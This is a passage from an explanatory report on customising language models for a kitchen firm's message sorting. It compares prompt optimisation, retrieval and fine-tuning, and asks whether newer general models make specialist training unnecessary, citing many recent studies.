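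HotpotQA produced one of GEPA's largest gains in the original paper. The system there had to search for its documents, which left a lot for better instructions to improve. Giummarra and colleagues instead gave both models ten paragraphs that included the two they needed, and the models already handled that well.

DeepSeek's gain in maths came mainly from changes to the output format. GEPA's prompt instructed the model to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in the format the grader accepted, which turned nearly correct answers into correct ones. Someone might have found the same fix by reading a few dozen failures.

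Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine strategies for choosing what the rewriting model reads, using five datasets and a search similar to GEPA's. Qwen3.5-9B both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts. Showing the rewriter only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a random mixture of successes and failures. Most of the 8.0 points came from one maths test, on which accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showing only failures lowered the score by 3.1 points.

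Testing the rewrites also mattered. When the rewriter saw no examples and its first attempt went straight to full scoring, the average gain was 1.4 points. The gain was 4.5 points when the software tried five such rewrites on small batches and continued only with one that beat the old prompt. Choosing the best rewrite by measuring performance gained 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 when a model chose by reading the rewrites. Zhou and Cheng ran each strategy once per dataset, so the smaller differences may be luck. The kitchen firm could reasonably start by showing the rewriter only failures, then try a mixture if the new prompts break too many old cases.

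### One prompt for each model

An optimised prompt may not work as well on another model. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, most of the gain from optimising on GPT-4.1 mini itself. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did not reliably help other models, and hand-written prompts beat them on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same problem can arise when a developer replaces a model with a newer version.

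Tuning a prompt for each model can also make a cheap model good enough. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) uses a banking benchmark on which different models could fail in different ways with the same prompt. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model, and one configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The experiment measured success on held-out tasks and the full cost of running the models at three budget settings. According to the title, the system matched a frontier model at 7% of the inference cost.

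Nambiar notes that the costs leave out developer time, which could outweigh the saving for a firm that handles a few thousand requests a month. Nambiar also notes that the method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A bank can check whether a transfer reached the right account, but judging whether a customer got good advice is much harder. The kitchen firm can identify failures fairly easily, because a team that receives the wrong message will usually forward it, which labels that message as a failure.

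The firm could also copy the routing, for example by running a small model twice on each message and sending the message to a frontier model whenever the two answers differ. As an invented example, if both small runs together cost 3% as much as one frontier run, and 4% of messages go on to the frontier model, the average cost is 3% + 4%, or 7% of the frontier price. The method misses messages that the small model gets wrong the same way twice.

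Results like these fit Ng's impression that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees fine-tuning could use something simpler. That share may have risen since his letter, *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, which appears to date from spring 2025, because models and prompt optimisers have both improved. Ng usually turns to fine-tuning only after prompting and simple multi-step workflows have failed, and most applications his teams build don't use it. He would fine-tune a customer-service chatbot that has to choose the right software function, for instance to issue a refund, if prompting gets it right 95% of the time and the business needs 99%.

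### When to stop rewriting

As with the 20 prompts tried on the test set, a development score can keep rising through luck alone. Giummarra and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much. If an optimiser tries k prompts on n cases, the best one will appear to have gained about

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

even if none of the prompts is really better than the original. Here σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new prompt's scores and the old one's. Suppose the firm tries 20 rewrites on 500 development messages, and each turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right on 5% of them. Then σ is about 0.22, and luck alone could produce a gain of about 2.4 points. If 20 rewrites have brought less than that, the firm has little reason to think the prompt got better.

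Testing on new cases is a more direct check. Giummarra and colleagues also tested SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions attached to the prompt. For Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt raised the score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the questions used for selection, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2 points. In Zhou and Cheng's experiments on IFBench, the nine strategies gained an average of 10.7 points on the cases used to choose prompts and 2.9 on the test cases. The firm should therefore stop optimising when scores level off on messages that the optimiser has never used.

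New rules can also break cases the prompt used to handle correctly. The rule that an overdue return outranks a double charge sorts the kettle message correctly, but it fails for a customer who is writing about being charged twice for a toaster and mentions an overdue refund only in passing. Someone then adds an exception, which causes its own mistakes. Gibson and Elmalaha, who worked on Airbnb's classifiers, compare this in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* to writing instructions for a peanut butter sandwich that nobody could misread.

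On GPQA, Zhou and Cheng's failures-only prompt fixed 26.4% of the wrong answers and broke 19.6% of the right ones. Most answers had been right, so it broke more than it fixed. Some of the changes may have been ordinary randomness, which the firm will see in its repeat runs. If the firm's last few rules broke about as many messages as they fixed, more rules are unlikely to help.

Longer prompts also cost more. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), one model reviews another's use of software tools. GEPA expanded the reviewer's instructions from 358 tokens to 1,599, and scores rose by 1.5 points on one part of the test and 2.8 on another. In the maths experiment with Qwen, GEPA's longer prompt increased total token use per answer by 63%, but answers arrived about 30% sooner because the model wrote less.

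For the kitchen firm, a 2,000-token prompt costs $16,000 per million messages at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, before any discount for repeated text. If an optimiser made the prompt 4.5 times longer, as in *Reinforced Agent*, the cost would rise to $72,000. A gain of 1.5 points would mean 15,000 more correctly sorted messages per million, at an extra cost of about $3.70 each. If forwarding a missorted message to the right team costs the firm less than that, the longer prompt isn't worth using.

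## Retrieving domain knowledge or training it in

Some errors persist however the prompt is reworded, because the model lacks a fact. A general model won't have learned, for example, that the kitchen firm promises refunds within ten working days, or that its customers still call a discontinued toaster "the red one". The firm can retrieve such facts for each message or try to train them into a model's weights. Training is unreliable for adding facts but can work very well for teaching a task. Experiments that seem to disagree about retrieval and training often differ in whether they measured knowledge of facts or performance on a task.

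### From documents to an answer

Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into chunks, because a single vector for a whole handbook would blur together everything it covers. For *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a fairly typical system to answer questions about events of 2024. They cut Wikipedia articles into chunks of 1,000 tokens, with neighbouring chunks sharing 300 tokens so that a sentence at a boundary usually appears whole in one of them. An embedding model turned each chunk into a vector, as in the system that gave RAG its name, and the software stored the vectors in an index.

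When a question arrived, the system converted it to a vector too and picked the 20 chunks with the closest vectors. A second model, called a reranker, then scored each of the 20 against the question, and the best four went into the prompt. The vector search is fast but rough because the embedding model processes each chunk only once, before any question is asked. The reranker is more accurate because it reads the question and the chunk together, but it has to run again for every chunk it scores, which makes it slower.

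Vector search is good at matching "money back" to a passage about refunds. It is worse at matching exact strings such as part numbers. Keyword search, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, has the opposite strengths, so many systems run both and combine the scores.

To let people check an answer, the software labels each passage with its document, section and date, and the prompt asks the model to cite the label beside each claim. Ordinary code can confirm that a cited passage was among those supplied, but not that it supports the claim, so a person still has to read a sample of the cited passages. *KARLA* (Crespin, 2026) describes a finer-grained method in which the model pulls individual facts from a structured knowledge base as it writes, so each fact can be traced to its source.

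One search is often not enough. A customer may ask whether the warranty on a replacement kettle runs from the first purchase or the second, and the warranty page may refer to a separate replacements policy. An agent can read the warranty page, search for that policy and then answer, but every extra search adds time and tokens.

If the set of documents is small, the firm can skip the search and put everything in the context window. A 35,000-token customer-service handbook, for example, would cost 28 cents per message at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, before any discount for repeated text. That is affordable for a few hundred hard complaints a week, but a million messages would cost $280,000, compared with $6,400 if each included only four passages of 200 tokens.

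### Failures to find and failures to use

Splitting documents also causes errors. Suppose the ten-day refund promise is at the end of one chunk and an exception for bank transfers is at the start of the next. If the search returns only the first chunk, the model will confidently give a bank-transfer customer the wrong date. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists such fragmentation among the reasons retrieval struggles with private documents. Retrieving a fixed number of passages may also leave out something the answer needs, and the model may overlook or misread the passages it does receive.

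When the system answers a message wrongly, pasting the correct document into the prompt by hand shows whether the search or the model failed. To measure the search overall, someone can record which document answers each development message and count how often the search returns it.

In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) measured the difference on a hard medical task. They collected 81 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Each model received a meta-analysis's title and had to write its conclusion, which three judge models scored from 0 to 5 against the published version. In one condition, the model got the abstracts of exactly the studies that the meta-analysis had used, typically about 11. In another, the system had to find them among 25,000 abstracts, 22,750 of which were random.

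Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 when given the right abstracts and 3.17 when the system searched for ten passages per query, so searching did not lower its score. Gemma 27B, a weaker open-weight model, fell from 2.58 to 2.31. No model scored above 3.17 in any condition, so even a perfect search would have left plenty of room for improvement. Some of that shortfall may be because the abstracts leave out details that the original researchers had. The search was easier than a company's would be, since a random abstract is simpler to rule out than last year's version of the same refund policy.

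When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract, all seven models wrote coherent conclusions from the false claims and scored about 1.0 to 1.2, below their scores with only the title. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less prone to this error. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, a 2026 survey, warns that with retrieval in general, a model will faithfully quote the wrong passage if the search returns it. The kitchen firm should therefore delete superseded policies from the index instead of relying on the model to identify them by date.

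### Why a trained-in fact may not come out again

Training the facts into the model would avoid the need to search for them. In *FineTuneBench* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tried this by using OpenAI's and Google's commercial training services to train five models on recent news, invented people, changed medical guidelines and renamed programming functions. OpenAI's models learned to repeat nearly all the new question-and-answer pairs. But on altered versions of the questions, the five models averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for updates to existing knowledge. After training on invented people's body weights, the best model's accuracy on yes/no questions, such as whether someone weighed over 150 pounds, rose only from 38% to 45%.

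Those models are long out of date, but newer experiments help explain the result. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one small model on facts written only as statements and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue. They then trained both on new facts, the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both models completed "The capital of X is" correctly at least 98% of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the model first trained only on statements got 0.2% right and the other got 97.0%.

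The statement-only model had still stored the capitals. When the list request ended in "is" instead of a colon, its accuracy rose to 81.4%. In a related run, accuracy on the colon version stayed at zero even after four times as much training. Earlier training on varied requests did help, even when the facts in that training were wrong or concerned currencies instead of capitals. So a model learns a fact separately from how to produce it in response to a particular form of request.

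These models had between 0.4 and 1.5 billion weights. Commercial models have already been trained on many kinds of question, so a change of punctuation is unlikely to make them fail as completely. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's models coped fairly well with reworded news questions. The models failed when a question required them to compare two facts, or when its date had changed and the right response was to decline to answer.

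Fine-tuned models also struggle with reversed questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that training on "A is B" does not teach a model that "B is A". If the firm trains a model on "the K40 kettle takes base plate 7715", the model may not be able to say which kettle takes that plate. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuned models failed on such reversals even with 16 attempts per question. Training the model to reason in writing before answering helped somewhat, but putting the facts in the prompt worked best.

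Facts also change, so a firm would have to keep adding new ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained 20 invented facts into a model with 4 billion weights, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and a test question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. When training just repeated each new fact in two formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after training on the twentieth. With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. The original model answered 91% correctly when its prompt contained the relevant fact, though the grading was more lenient.

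Whether the model retained an old fact depended mainly on how it was taught later ones. In a separate test with ten later facts, accuracy on the original fact was 8% to 9% when the later training was repetitive and 44% to 48% when it was varied, however the model had learned the original. If the kitchen firm retrained its model each month on a sentence about the newest policy, the model could lose most of what it had learned in earlier rounds.

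### How unfamiliar facts raise invention

Training on new facts can also make a model worse at questions it used to answer correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first established which of a set of trivia facts a Google model already knew, by asking about each one many times with different examples in the prompt. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the known ones quickly and the unknown ones slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had absorbed. Their fitted formula was

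accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, but only because the model had not yet learned the new facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained no unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

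Most of the damage came from interference between similar names. Training on facts about invented places with plausible names degraded the model's knowledge of real ones, and the harm grew with the number of such facts. Training on facts about random identifier codes did almost no harm, even with a million of them. Penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions cut the drop in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, kept accuracy on the old facts at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. This could suit a firm that wants to train a model on its conventions and leave the facts to retrieval.

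The mix of facts in the training data matters as well as their number. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that a model hallucinated more when everything it saw about one type of knowledge was new. This predicted hallucination better than the overall proportion of new facts did. Adding back a few familiar facts late in training reduced hallucination.

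Longer answers carry the same risk. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke the answers in a training set into individual claims and checked which ones the base model could recall when asked in several ways. They then trained copies of the model on the same prompts but kept different claims in the answers. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in biographies written by the model trained only on claims the base model could recall, compared with 39.5% for a model trained on answers in which half the claims were unfamiliar. Part of the improvement came from caution, as the model trained only on recallable claims declined 214 of 500 requests, against 13 for the other, and produced fewer correct claims in total.

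The kitchen firm could run into this without meaning to teach the model a fact. Its past replies to customers contain sentences such as "Your refund left our bank on 3 March", where the clerk took the date from an order record. If the training input contains only the customer's message, the model has no way of knowing the date and will learn to write plausible ones. The firm can add the order record to the training input or remove such sentences from the answers.

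### Retrieval and training compared

Yang and colleagues compared retrieval with training on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about the events of 2024, which were too recent for the models to have seen. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, got 27.6% right unaided, little better than guessing among four options. Further training on the raw articles raised this to 32.0%, and retrieval raised it to 65.4%. Fine-tuning on questions and answers did best, at 81.3%.

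That last figure probably isn't evidence for training facts in, because the training and test questions came from the same articles and the model only had to pick an option. The same kind of training also raised its score from about 35% to 80% on a science test, where it could not rely on having seen the answers in this way, so much of the gain probably came from learning to handle that sort of question. *DKL* (2026), a paper from IBM and the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras, notes that training on raw text also weakens a model's existing ability to follow instructions, so the model then needs another round of instruction training.

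Medicine offers two studies that seem to contradict each other. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a general open-weight model with 4 billion weights, against MedGemma 4B, a version trained further on medical material. Each answered 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with and without retrieved passages:

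| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| General model (Gemma 3 4B) | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| Medically trained model (MedGemma 4B) | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training added 6.8 points (p < 0.0001 on McNemar's test), while neither change from retrieval was statistically significant. In MedMeta, documents helped more than medical training. When models with 27 billion weights had to write conclusions without any documents, MedGemma scored 2.17 and Gemma 1.77. With the right abstracts supplied, they scored 2.72 and 2.58, a difference that was not significant. The abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.81, about twice the 0.40 that medical training had added.

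When the system had to search for the abstracts and kept five per query, MedGemma was still 0.31 ahead, though the margins of error overlapped. A specialist model may perform better with an imperfect search because it can fill in some of what the search missed.

The main difference between the studies is probably the task. An exam question describes the patient in full, and the student has to reason from the symptoms to a diagnosis. A meta-analysis's conclusion depends on what particular studies found, and a model that hasn't read them can only guess. Another difference is that Buskila's system searched explanations written for a different medical exam, while the MedMeta models received the studies the conclusion was based on. Buskila's search returned something for 96% of questions, but a passage can be about the right disease and still not help with the diagnosis.

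Model size may also matter, as Buskila suggests, because a small model may struggle to read three new passages while solving the problem. But size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3 8B, only twice the size of Buskila's models, improved from 2.27 to 2.72 on MedMeta when it received the right abstracts, and an even smaller model gained from retrieval in a study of personalisation on a phone.

In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) tested a model with 3 billion weights on seven tasks that depend on a person's past behaviour, such as predicting the rating someone will give a product. Retrieval put the user's four most relevant past records in the prompt. For each task, they also trained one LoRA adapter on other people's records, so it contained nothing about the test users. The table gives scores out of 100. The first four tasks measure accuracy,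 and the last three measure how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote.

| Task | Neither | Retrieval | Adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper the user cited | 50.0 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 71.6 |
| Movie tags | 13.6 | 27.8 | 46.8 | 54.7 |
| News categories | 25.6 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 74.1 |
| Product ratings | 43.7 | 64.8 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| News headlines | 13.6 | 14.8 | 17.6 | 21.1 |
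| Titles of scholarly papers | 33.1 | 33.6 | 45.5 | 48.2 |
| Rewording tweets | 39.5 | 41.4 | 51.6 | 53.5 |

The adapter beat retrieval on six of the seven tasks, and combining the two did best on all seven. The exception was guessing which of two papers a researcher had cited. The model needs to see the researcher's earlier writing to do this, and an adapter trained on other people's records can't supply it. Retrieval alone scored barely above chance, because the untrained model had the right records but made little use of them. The combination scored 71.6.

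Geyko and colleagues also trained a second adapter on each user's own history. This helped a lot on only one task, movie tagging, where accuracy rose from 36.1% to 48.8%. Most of that gain came from the few users with at least 100 records, who improved by 17 points on average, while those with fewer improved by between 0 and 4. Retrieval is the better choice for users with short histories.

C3 AI's programming system is the strongest case here for training a model on private knowledge. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, describes a test of 97 real tasks. In each task, the model fills in an empty function from a description, and software runs the finished code to check whether it works. Frontier models passed 11% of the tasks with retrieval and about 60% as agents. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a single search of the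 documentation was not measurably better than having no documentation. Narwhal, the company's own model with 27 billion weights, passed 74% and took under a second per task, while the agents took about two minutes.

C3 AI built Narwhal by continuing the pretraining of an open-weight model on the company's code, then using reinforcement learning, with a judge model scoring its answers. Narwhal succeeded where Yang and colleagues gained little from raw text, but the training data differed. An event from 2024 may appear in one article, while the patterns of a programming system recur across many files, often in different combinations. The code is therefore closer to the varied examples that worked for O'Neill and colleagues than to a single statement of a fact.

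The test had only 97 tasks, so each of the higher scores has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points either way. Newer general models have since come out. The comparison also put retrieval at a disadvantage, since one search is a poor way to learn an unfamiliar programming system. Agents with the same weights closed most of the gap, so the models could get much of what they needed by searching repeatedly and acting on what they found. A firm that can wait two minutes for an answer might not need to train anything, but that is too slow for suggestions that appear as a programmer types.

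### What to fetch and what to train in

The kitchen firm should retrieve information that changes often, such as prices, delivery times and the refund promise, and information that a customer, manager or regulator may want to check.

Confidential information also belongs in the document store, because retrieval software can check who is asking and search only the files that person may open. A model's weights have no such permissions, so anything it learned in training may appear in an answer to any user. If the firm trained a model on its supplier contracts, it would have to assume that a customer could extract the prices.

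Training suits knowledge that is spread across thousands of examples and changes slowly. This includes the language customers use, such as product nicknames and misspellings; conventions, such as the rule that an overdue refund outranks a double charge; and procedures, such as writing code for C3 AI's platform. No single passage contains all of this, so a search has no definitive passage to return. But a convention that can be written down briefly should stay in the prompt until the prompt becomes too long or the model keeps misapplying the convention.

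If the firm combines the two methods, its training examples should include retrieved passages, as OpenAI advises. Thomson Reuters, which trained a model further on its legal archive, also trains it to use the company's search systems, according to Lorica. For messages like the one about the kettle, the firm could vary the refund policy in the retrieved passages, promising five days in some, ten in others and twenty in the rest, and change the correct category to match. If every example promised ten days, the model could learn the number and ignore the passage.

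## Will the next general model close the gap?

General models will keep changing after the kitchen firm trains its small model. Today the trained model gets 10% of messages wrong and the prompted general model gets 15% wrong. If the next general release also reaches 10%, the firm will have paid for labelling, training and testing to stay ahead for a few months. If general models are still at 15% in two years, that spending could be well worth it.

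Companies that sell customisation tend to argue against waiting for the next general model, because they think general models have reached a plateau. For example, Mistral, a French AI company that adapts models to its customers' needs, sponsored an *MIT Technology Review* article which declared that the tenfold leaps in general models were over.

### What "plateau" can mean

The word could mean that general ability has stopped rising, so new models are barely better than old ones at anything. It could mean that scores on a particular task are saturated, so better models no longer raise them. Or it could mean that each upgrade is worth less to a given user than the one before, even though models are still improving.

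Each upgrade can be worth less to a user than the last, even when models improve at a steady rate. Suppose every release removes a third of the kitchen firm's remaining errors, so the error rate falls from 15% to 10%, then to 6.7%, then to 4.4%. For every million messages, the first upgrade prevents 50,000 from going to the wrong team, the second 33,000 and the third 22,000. The firm would be right to care less about each upgrade, but this is a poor argument for training, because once the general model's error rate is down to 4.4%, the firm has little left to gain from a trained model either.

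### General ability is still rising

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, so the tenfold leaps have continued on this measure.

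Scores have risen even faster on *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

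Epoch AI also found that progress on several measures of ability clearly sped up, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because software can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

General ability is therefore still rising, at least where answers are checkable. But this is little evidence about the kitchen firm's 15%. A clerk sorts the kettle message in a few seconds, so the model isn't failing because the task is too long. The remaining errors come from vague definitions, missing facts and the firm's own conventions, and a model that can work for 27 hours instead of 13 won't necessarily handle those any better.

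### Saturation on a single task

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what newer models get better at. The researchers tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and also used the institute's existing results on hacking challenges. Each model tried each task several times with a very large token budget. A newer model could improve by solving tasks that older ones could not, by using fewer tokens on tasks within its reach, or by solving those tasks more consistently.

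Newer models could solve more tasks on all six tests in this part of the analysis, and the newly solved tasks tended to be harder. They were also more consistent on five of the tests, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. They were no more consistent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that software grades against criteria written by physicians, although they could pass slightly more of its cases and used fewer tokens.

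Extra computing also barely improved HealthBench scores. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though that figure comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The flat HealthBench result may be partly due to the judge, since a model as small as GPT-4o-mini might not be able to tell a good medical answer from a better one.

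The kitchen firm's task is probably closer to HealthBench than to FrontierMath, since a model can't work out how long a refund normally takes by reasoning for longer. But the firm should still try a higher effort setting before concluding that the score has levelled off. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early while most of the later ones kept improving with more tokens, so a test with a small token budget would have missed much of the newer models' advantage.

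Models can score almost perfectly on a test without mastering its subject. The medical benchmark by Zhao and colleagues included 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, and all ten models got between 311 and 318 right. On cases built from real laboratory reports, the same models scored between 0.18 and 0.45 out of 1. A hospital that tested only guideline recall would conclude that a newer model couldn't help, even though none of the ten could yet handle its patients' results well.

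*LiveClin* (2026), a test built from clinical cases, goes further and takes its results as a sign that automatic gains from general upgrades have ended. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored highest. On a sample of 100 cases, both did slightly better than attending physicians but worse than chief physicians. These results are weak evidence that the gains have ended, because the two models came out four months apart in 2025 and OpenAI has released many models since. Even if a comparison shows that a newer model didn't beat an older one, the next model still might.

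Reliability can also improve after an average score has stopped changing. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests whether models succeed on every repeated run and every close variant of tasks that people find simple. Models from several makers fail some of these tasks. A benchmark that records only whether a model can ever solve a task would give full credit to one that succeeds on the first try and fails on the second.

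The kitchen firm could run a similar test by writing four rewordings of each of 100 messages, such as "no sign of my kettle money yet", and counting how often a model sorts all four the same way. A new release might leave the error rate at 15% but make the errors more predictable, and so easier to fix with a rule.

### A new model with the old prompt

Many firms upgrade by changing only the model's name in their software. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested how this affects accuracy. Models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query from 0 to 3, and accuracy was the percentage of grades that exactly matched a human's. Like the kitchen firm's job, this task requires a model to read a short text and pick a label.

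They used two prompts from earlier research and never changed them. The direct prompt sets out the criteria and asks for a grade. The rubric prompt has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions about the query, then derives the grade from those ratings. These are some of the results on the 2019 test data, with the oldest release first:

| Model family | Releases | Direct prompt (%) | Rubric prompt (%) |
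|---|---|---|---|
| GPT mini | 4o → 5 → 5.4 | 55.8 → 35.6 → 35.1 | 39.0 → 45.1 → 44.5 |
| GPT nano | 4.1 → 5 → 5.4 | 39.4 → 41.0 → 51.1 | 47.8 → 44.2 → 49.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.5 → 3.5 → 3.6 → 3.7 → 3.8 | 42.7 → 47.6 → 48.3 → 45.0 → 46.7 | 44.8 → 52.2 → 49.8 → 52.6 → 52.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 2.5 → 3.1 → 3.5 | 45.1 → 46.8 → 54.1 | 44.6 → 52.1 → 52.7 |
| Qwen, 7 to 9 billion weights | 2.5 → 3 → 3.5 | 58.1 → 42.8 → 36.1 | 47.9 → 15.2 → 56.4 |

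Gemini Flash Lite improved steadily, while Gemini Flash improved once and then levelled off. GPT-5 mini scored 20 points lower than GPT-4o mini with one prompt and 6 points higher with the other. Qwen's scores with the direct prompt fell with each release, while its rubric scores fell sharply and then rose to their highest level. Repeated runs of the Gemini models differed by less than 0.1 points, so random variation in the models' output doesn't explain the swings.

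Even an upgrade that raises average accuracy breaks some answers that used to be right. Yu and colleagues report that, with the direct prompt, GPT-5 mini broke 28.0% of the grades that GPT-4o mini had got right, but their other figures fit only if such percentages are shares of all the passages. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, for example, the new model broke 6.7% and fixed 21.8%, and accuracy rose by the difference, 15 points. If the 28.0% is also a share of all the passages, GPT-5 mini misgraded nearly half of those that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly.

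To find out why models lose correct answers, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models. With the direct prompt, the most common fault was fixating on a single keyword or detail, which caused 31% of the losses. With the rubric prompt, a third of the losses came from grading marginally relevant passages as completely irrelevant, and 18% came from sound reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it. Better prompt wording might fix many of these faults.

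The study therefore measures how much performance drops when a prompt is reused on a newer model without re-tuning. It can't show that newer models are worse at the task, because nobody adjusted the instructions to suit them. The models were also mostly the small, cheap ones in each family, but a firm sorting millions of messages would probably choose one of those. The drop from 55.8% to 35.6% is a good reason to test before switching.

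Upgrades can be uneven on long tasks too. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models 36 engineering and research tasks, each with a working but poor solution to improve over several hours, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Between one release and the next, Moonshot's Kimi rose from 0.40 to 0.46, Xiaomi's MiMo from 0.37 to 0.45 and MiniMax's model from 0.24 to 0.27, but Alibaba's Qwen fell from 0.37 to 0.27. This is compatible with METR's steep curve, since the best available model can improve quickly while some model families get worse. A firm willing to change supplier benefits from the faster improvement.

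### Whether specialists keep their lead

Medicine has the longest record of specialist models competing with general ones. In early 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared models on three tasks using hospital notes, which are full of abbreviations and broken grammar. Clinical models with 345 million weights, fine-tuned on labelled examples, clearly beat GPT-3, which was about 500 times larger but was only prompted. The researchers had tried 10 to 20 prompts.

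General models soon overtook many specialised models on tests of knowledge. With prompting alone, GPT-4 reached 90.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, according to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024). In 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights whose training text was about half financial. Within months, Li, Chan and colleagues reported in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* that GPT-4 beat it at judging the sentiment of financial news and at answering questions about company reports.

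Later studies seem to disagree about whether medical training is worth anything:

- *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared nine medical models with the general models they came from. Once the researchers had optimised the prompts separately for each model, medical training brought only limited improvement.
- *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on clinical text and found that most medical ones did worse than general ones, partly because their makers had started from outdated base models.
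- *Medmarks* (2026) compared recent medical models with their own base models and found gains on most datasets.
- *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models other than MedGemma-27B did not beat several of the general ones. It warns that the models also differed in age and scale, so the result does not show that medical training is ineffective.

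Most of the disagreement comes from mixing two comparisons. A specialist model usually beats its own base model, as MedGemma beat Gemma by 6.8 points in Buskila's test, though the gain is sometimes small. The same specialist often loses to the best general model of the day, which is larger and newer. Its lead over its base model stays the same because neither model changes, but any lead over the best general model shrinks with every release.

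*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised science models with general models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science, most of which require reading an image such as a spectrum or a microscope picture. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% accuracy. The four science models averaged 25.0%, and the best reached 29.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%.

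All four science models belong to one family, Intern, while the general group includes the strongest models from several companies. Many of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models tested. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate specialisation from scale or training. But their error analysis suggests why extra scientific training might not help much. The most common error was misreading fine detail in an image, such as a value on a curve, which more scientific text wouldn't correct.

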